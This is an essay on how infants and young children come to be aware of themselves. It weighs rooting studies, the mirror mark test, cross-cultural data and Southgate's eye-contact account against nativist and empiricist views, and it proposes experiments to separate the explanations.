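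Psychologists use "self-awareness" for at least three abilities. The first is telling one's own body apart from other things, as a dog does when it has an itch and scratches its own ear rather than another dog's. The second is recognising oneself, for instance in a mirror or a photograph. The third, which Hume and the rationalists disagreed about, is thinking of oneself as a subject, as in the thought "I am in pain". The dog can scratch its own ear without thinking "I itch". It is harder to say whether a child can recognise her own face without thinking "that's me".

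### Newborns and their own touch

A newborn touched on the cheek tends to turn towards the touch with an open mouth, a response psychologists call rooting. In *Differential Rooting Response by Neonates*, Rochat and Hespos (1997) compared how five newborns and eleven four-week-olds responded when their own hand happened to touch their cheek and when an experimenter's finger did. The newborns rooted more at the finger, while the four-week-olds rooted more at their own hand. Rochat and Hespos took these results as evidence of an innate ability to distinguish one's own touch from someone else's.

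Both results fit the claim that infants can tell the two touches apart. But five newborns are a very small sample, and infants wouldn't need a sense of self to produce these results. A hand on one's own cheek produces two feelings, one in the cheek and one in the hand, while another person's finger produces only one. An infant could respond differently in the two cases without thinking of any of these feelings as her own.

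Touraton, Lejeune and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence of Self‐Awareness in Preterm Infants*, repeated the comparison with 27 babies born early. A paediatrician either touched the corner of the baby's mouth or guided the baby's own hand there. The researchers expected a stronger response to the paediatrician's finger, but found the reverse. The babies opened their mouths or put out their tongues 35.7 per cent of the time with their own hand and 24.9 per cent of the time with the finger. Responses to the two kinds of touch did not differ significantly on three other measures.

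These babies were born at about 31 weeks of pregnancy on average and took the test four weeks later, about five weeks before their due dates. They were less mature than the newborns in the 1997 study, yet they responded like the four-week-olds, who had been out of the womb for about as long. This suggests that the change in rooting depends more on experience since birth than on an inborn timetable.

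The evidence for this is weak, though. Touraton and colleagues recruited ten more babies after the results from the first nineteen came close to statistical significance, which makes a chance finding more likely. They also found no correlation between a baby's response and its age in days.

Filippetti, Johnson and colleagues (2013), in *Body Perception in Newborns*, studied how forty babies between 12 and 103 hours old combined touch with sight. Each baby watched a video of a paintbrush stroking another infant's face while an experimenter stroked the baby's cheek, either at the same moment or five seconds out of step. The half who saw the face upright looked for an average of 54.5 seconds when the strokes matched and 39.3 seconds when they didn't. The half who saw it upside down looked for 40.8 seconds when the strokes matched and 46.4 seconds when they didn't, a difference that could easily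 be due to chance. In a later experiment with twenty newborns, Filippetti, Orioli and colleagues (2015), in *Newborn Body Perception*, found that babies also preferred to watch the brush touch the part of the face where they felt it.

The researchers concluded that the basic processes of body perception are present at birth, but acknowledged that they didn't know whether the babies took the face on the screen to be their own. Newborns already respond differently to upright and upside-down faces, so they may notice the timing of a touch more easily on an upright face.

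In *Self-Unity as Ground Zero of Learning and Development* (2019), Rochat adds that newborns adjust their posture when moving patterns make it look as if they are moving, much as adults in a stationary train feel that they are moving when the next train pulls out. Based on such findings, he attributes "implicit self-awareness" to newborns. If this means only that babies respond to their own bodies in special ways, an empiricist can agree. Descartes's critic Regius had said that the mind needs an inborn faculty but no inborn ideas, and such a faculty is enough to explain what newborns do in these experiments.

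### The mark on the nose

The best-known test of self-recognition uses a mirror and a spot of colour. According to *Wild recognition* (2025), a trial with wild baboons, the psychologists Gordon Gallup and Beulah Amsterdam devised it independently, Gallup for primates and Amsterdam for children. In a typical version, a child sees herself in a mirror. An experimenter covers the mirror, secretly puts a blue dot on the child's nose, and uncovers the mirror about ten seconds later. The child passes if she looks at her reflection and touches her own nose. Southgate (2026), in *How does the developing mind construct a self?*, reports that in Western countries about half of children pass by 18 months and almost all by 24 months.

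The child is in much the same position as Perry in front of the supermarket mirrors. A child who reaches for the dot in the mirror seems to be thinking about another child, while one who wipes her own nose seems to have realised "that's me". But Perry also thinks that we can act on what we see without representing ourselves, and a toddler might simply learn that a spot *there* in the mirror goes with a place *here* on the face.

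A child may also be able to think "I" long before she passes the mirror test, as Shoemaker's point about waving at mirrors suggests. So even if passing requires the concept of a self, it shows only that the child had acquired the concept by that age.

The mirror test seems to measure more than skill with mirrors. Southgate reports that children who pass are also more likely to use personal pronouns, show embarrassment, and comfort or feel for others. Grosse Wiesmann, Rothmaler and colleagues (2025), in *The self-reference memory bias is preceded by an other-reference bias in infancy*, compared the mirror test with a memory test in which some objects belonged to the infant and some to another person. In one of their experiments, 73 infants took the mirror test. The 18-month-olds who failed it prioritized the other person's objects in memory, while those who passed prioritized their own. Adults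 likewise remember things better when those things concern them.

Yeung, Askitis and colleagues (2022), in *Emerging Self-Representation Presents a Challenge When Perspectives Conflict*, also found that, at the same age, only children who recognised themselves showed signs of conflict when their own view of a situation differed from another person's. Children counted as recognising themselves if they touched the mark, used a word such as "me", or said their own name in front of the mirror. The groups did not differ on other measures of mental development, so general cleverness probably doesn't explain the results. But both studies compare children who already differ, so they can't show that a new concept of the self caused the changes in memory and in how children handle perspectives.

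Children in different places don't all pass the mirror test at about the same age, so a nativist can't cite their results as the regular schedule that triggering predicts. In 2012 Kärtner, Keller and colleagues reported higher pass rates among children of 16 to 21 months in German and Indian cities than in rural India and Cameroon. Broesch and colleagues (2011) tested children from 18 months to six years old, and in some non-Western places hardly any of them touched the mark.

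These figures don't show that children in such places lack a concept of themselves. Five-year-olds argue about whose turn it is, which requires one. Broesch and colleagues suggested that the children may recognise themselves but not act on it, because societies differ in how far they encourage children to act on their own initiative. If that is right, the figures don't support the view that the concept is derived from experience either. A later pass might reflect how a child has learned to behave when something odd happens in front of an adult, rather than how much relevant experience she needed to acquire the concept.

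### Do young children know more about minds than they could have learned?

Carruthers defends nativism with a more general argument about children's understanding of minds. By the time they start school, children explain what people do by what those people see, want, feel and believe. Nobody teaches them to do this, and they can observe only other people's behaviour, which many different theories could explain. Yet nearly all children arrive at much the same theory within a few years. Carruthers concludes that much of the theory is innate.

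This again applies the argument from excess, but to a body of knowledge instead of a single concept. It bears on the self because, as Locke said, a truth can't be innate unless the ideas in it are innate too. If children are born disposed to believe that injuries hurt people, they must also be disposed to think of *someone* who is hurt.

Carruthers's argument depends on its estimate of how much evidence the child has. A four-year-old has spent her life among people who talk about what they want and think, and she has had wants and thoughts of her own. If Chisholm or Zahavi is right that inner awareness presents a subject, she has had direct evidence about at least one subject. Carruthers's argument can't refute them, because it works for the concept of a subject only if experience doesn't supply that concept. An empiricist could also accept that children have some inborn help, such as a tendency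 to look where other people are looking, without accepting that they have an inborn theory.

Even if the concept of a subject is innate, a child who can think "someone is hurt" must still come to think "I am hurt". Southgate's account of infancy concerns that step.

### Southgate: a self built from other people's looks

Victoria Southgate, a psychologist at the University of Copenhagen, thinks that infants start with no representation of themselves. This would explain why younger infants, and 18-month-olds who fail the mirror test, favour other people's perspectives, since an infant who can't represent her own point of view can't weigh it against someone else's.

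Southgate wants to explain how a child first acquires "a skeleton self-concept", which represents only something that perceives and that other people can perceive, right now. This is close to the concept of the minimal self. Memories, traits and a past and future come later. The proposal runs roughly as follows:

1. When somebody looks an infant in the eye, the infant's heart speeds up or slows down. The infant doesn't notice a steady heartbeat, but may notice an unexpected change.
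2. The brain's response to the heartbeat marks the resulting feeling as belonging to the body. After many such episodes the infant connects eye contact with that feeling.
3. By the end of the first year, infants expect that a person who is looking is looking *at* something. If someone looks behind a screen, they expect something to be there.
4. So when someone looks at the infant, she expects a target and forms a placeholder for it, the thought of something not yet identified.
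5. She fills the placeholder with the bodily feeling, and this is the beginning of her concept of herself.

Some findings fit the view that the concept of a self depends on the amount of a certain kind of experience. Infants can distinguish a shape that bounces in time with their own heartbeat from one that doesn't, and six-month-olds who did better on such a test tended to have had more eye contact with their caregivers. In another study, mutual eye contact at three months predicted mirror recognition at 18 to 20 months. *Maternal Interaction Relates to Neural Processing of Self‐Related Multisensory Information in 5‐Month‐Olds* (2025) cites evidence that mothers' imitation and prompt responses also predict mirror recognition. But the researchers only observed these differences between families, so something else may explain the results. For example, parents who gaze at their babies a good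 deal may also play with them in front of mirrors.

Each side could claim part of the proposal. Hume could welcome it because the infant forms the concept by combining a feeling with something else. But the thought that a look has a target comes from what infants expect of other people, not from the heartbeat, and a nativist may say that this expectation is inborn. Carruthers might also be partly right. Infants could have an inborn idea of someone who sees and wants things, apply it to the people around them, and only later discover that it applies to themselves. This would reverse Leibniz's view that we start from our own "I" and extend it to other beings.

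The last step is the least convincing. The infant feels only one heart, so she can't connect the look with somebody else's body by mistake. But this doesn't explain how she comes to think of that body as herself. She might think only that the look goes with this feeling, as thunder goes with lightning. Being looked at also seems more likely to teach her that she is something people see than that she is someone who sees. Southgate says that the first self-concept includes both ideas, but the five steps explain only the idea of being seen.

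Children born blind also learn to think and talk about themselves, without ever seeing anyone look at them. Southgate can reply that voices and affectionate touch also change an infant's heart rate, and that speech addressed to infants seems to create a similar expectation. Chimpanzees are a harder case, since some pass the mark test. Southgate thinks that a conceptual self-representation may exist only in humans, partly because mutual gaze is rarer and briefer in other primates. But if chimpanzees pass without the concept, toddlers might too, and passing would no longer show when children acquire it. If chimpanzees do have the concept, they seem to have acquired it without much eye contact.

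### Practice with touches, lights and mirrors

Chinn and colleagues (2024) tried to change when children first recognise themselves in a mirror. According to UT Austin's *First Recognition of Self in the Mirror Is Spurred by Touch*, they began when the children were about 14 months old, before most children can do this. They put small vibrating discs on the foreheads and cheeks of one group, and the children reached up to touch them. Then the researchers turned each child towards a mirror and watched as the child reached for the discs again. A control group visited the laboratory and saw the mirrors but wore no discs. The researchers tested both groups every month until the children recognised themselves or reached 21 months.

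The children who more often touched their faces recognised themselves about two months earlier than usual. The control group also had mirrors, so time spent with mirrors can't explain the difference between the groups. The two-month figure is less clear evidence of the discs' effect, because it compares the children who touched their faces most with the usual age of recognition, and those children might have differed in other ways.

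UT Austin presents the study as a challenge to the assumption that self-recognition is "hardwired", but the practice could have worked in at least three ways. It may have taught the children the concept of a self, or triggered a concept that their minds supplied. Or it may have taught them where things are on their own faces, which helps anyone trying to touch a spot they see in a mirror.

The last explanation requires the fewest assumptions and fits the procedure best, because the children practised almost exactly what the test requires, reaching for a place on their face while looking in a mirror. The other two don't easily explain why the discs mattered. By 14 months a child has felt many touches, including on the face. If an ordinary touch were enough to trigger the concept, one should have done so long before. And if touches supply the concept's content, a defender of that view must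 explain what a buzzing disc adds that a flannel or a kiss didn't.

Experiments with rhesus monkeys also suggest that training can improve performance on the mark test without supplying a concept. *Rhesus Monkeys (Macaca mulatta) Do Recognize Themselves in the Mirror* (2010) notes that, with few exceptions, macaques had failed the test even after long exposure to mirrors and training. Chang and colleagues (2017) trained three monkeys to touch a spot of laser light that they could see only in a mirror, on a board beside them. After several weeks, the monkeys touched the light when it fell on their own faces, where it had never fallen during training. They also passed the usual mark test, and back in their cages they used mirrors to inspect parts of their bodies they couldn't otherwise see.

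The monkeys' behavior was more than a learned trick, because nobody had taught them to touch their faces or inspect themselves. But it is hard to see how pointing at lights on a board could give them the idea of a subject of experience. More probably, they learned how places in a mirror correspond to places around them, then used this knowledge for their own purposes. They may have had some concept of themselves all along, or they may have needed only the ability to keep track of their own bodies.

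*Spontaneous expression of mirror self-recognition in monkeys* (Liu, Liu and Huang, 2017), a commentary on the experiment, points out that passing the test can be evidence of self-recognition, but failing it can't easily prove its absence. The 2010 study supports this. Its monkeys used the mirror to examine the brain-recording implants fixed to their heads, perhaps because an implant interested them more than a dab of dye. *Wild recognition* adds that animals rarely meet clear reflections in nature. An animal that doesn't understand mirrors, or doesn't care about the mark, can therefore fail the test and still know a good deal about itself.

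### An experiment that would separate the explanations

To find out what the practice did, researchers would have to measure its effect without a mirror. They could use a memory test like that of Grosse Wiesmann and colleagues and a perspective test like that of Yeung and colleagues.

They could assign toddlers of about 14 months at random to several groups. One group would practise finding vibrating discs on their own faces for a few minutes, and another for several weeks, with no mirror in either case. A third would spend the same weeks finding discs on a doll, and a fourth would play with mirrors. All the children would then take the mirror test and the other tests every month. The three explanations predict different results:

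| What the practice does | Mirror test | Memory and perspective tests | Amount and kind of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaches only a skill useful with mirrors | Earlier passes | No change | More practice helps, on the mirror test only |
| Triggers the concept | Earlier passes | Earlier change | A few minutes do as much as weeks, and different kinds of practice work equally well |
| Teaches the concept | Earlier passes | Earlier change | More practice helps more, and only practice with one's own body works |

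If the memory and perspective tests showed no change, the practice would not have affected the concept of a self, and the 2024 result would be about faces and mirrors. If they did show a change, the most important comparison would be between a few minutes of practice and several weeks. If the effect depended strongly on the amount and kind of practice, that would be good evidence against triggering as Fodor first described it, in which the cause can be unrelated to the concept. A quick effect would be weaker evidence against derivation, because Hume thought a child could get the idea of scarlet from seeing it once.

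Another comparison is between premature and full-term babies. Suppose doctors followed healthy children born two months early and tested them in their second year. If the concept of a self depends on a timetable of growth, these children should acquire it at the usual age counted from conception, which is about two months later after birth than for full-term children. If it depends on time spent with other people, or on handling one's own body outside the womb, they should acquire it at the usual age counted from birth. A delay would be hard to interpret because early birth can affect the brain in other ways. If the children showed no delay, nativists would have to explain why their timetable starts at birth.
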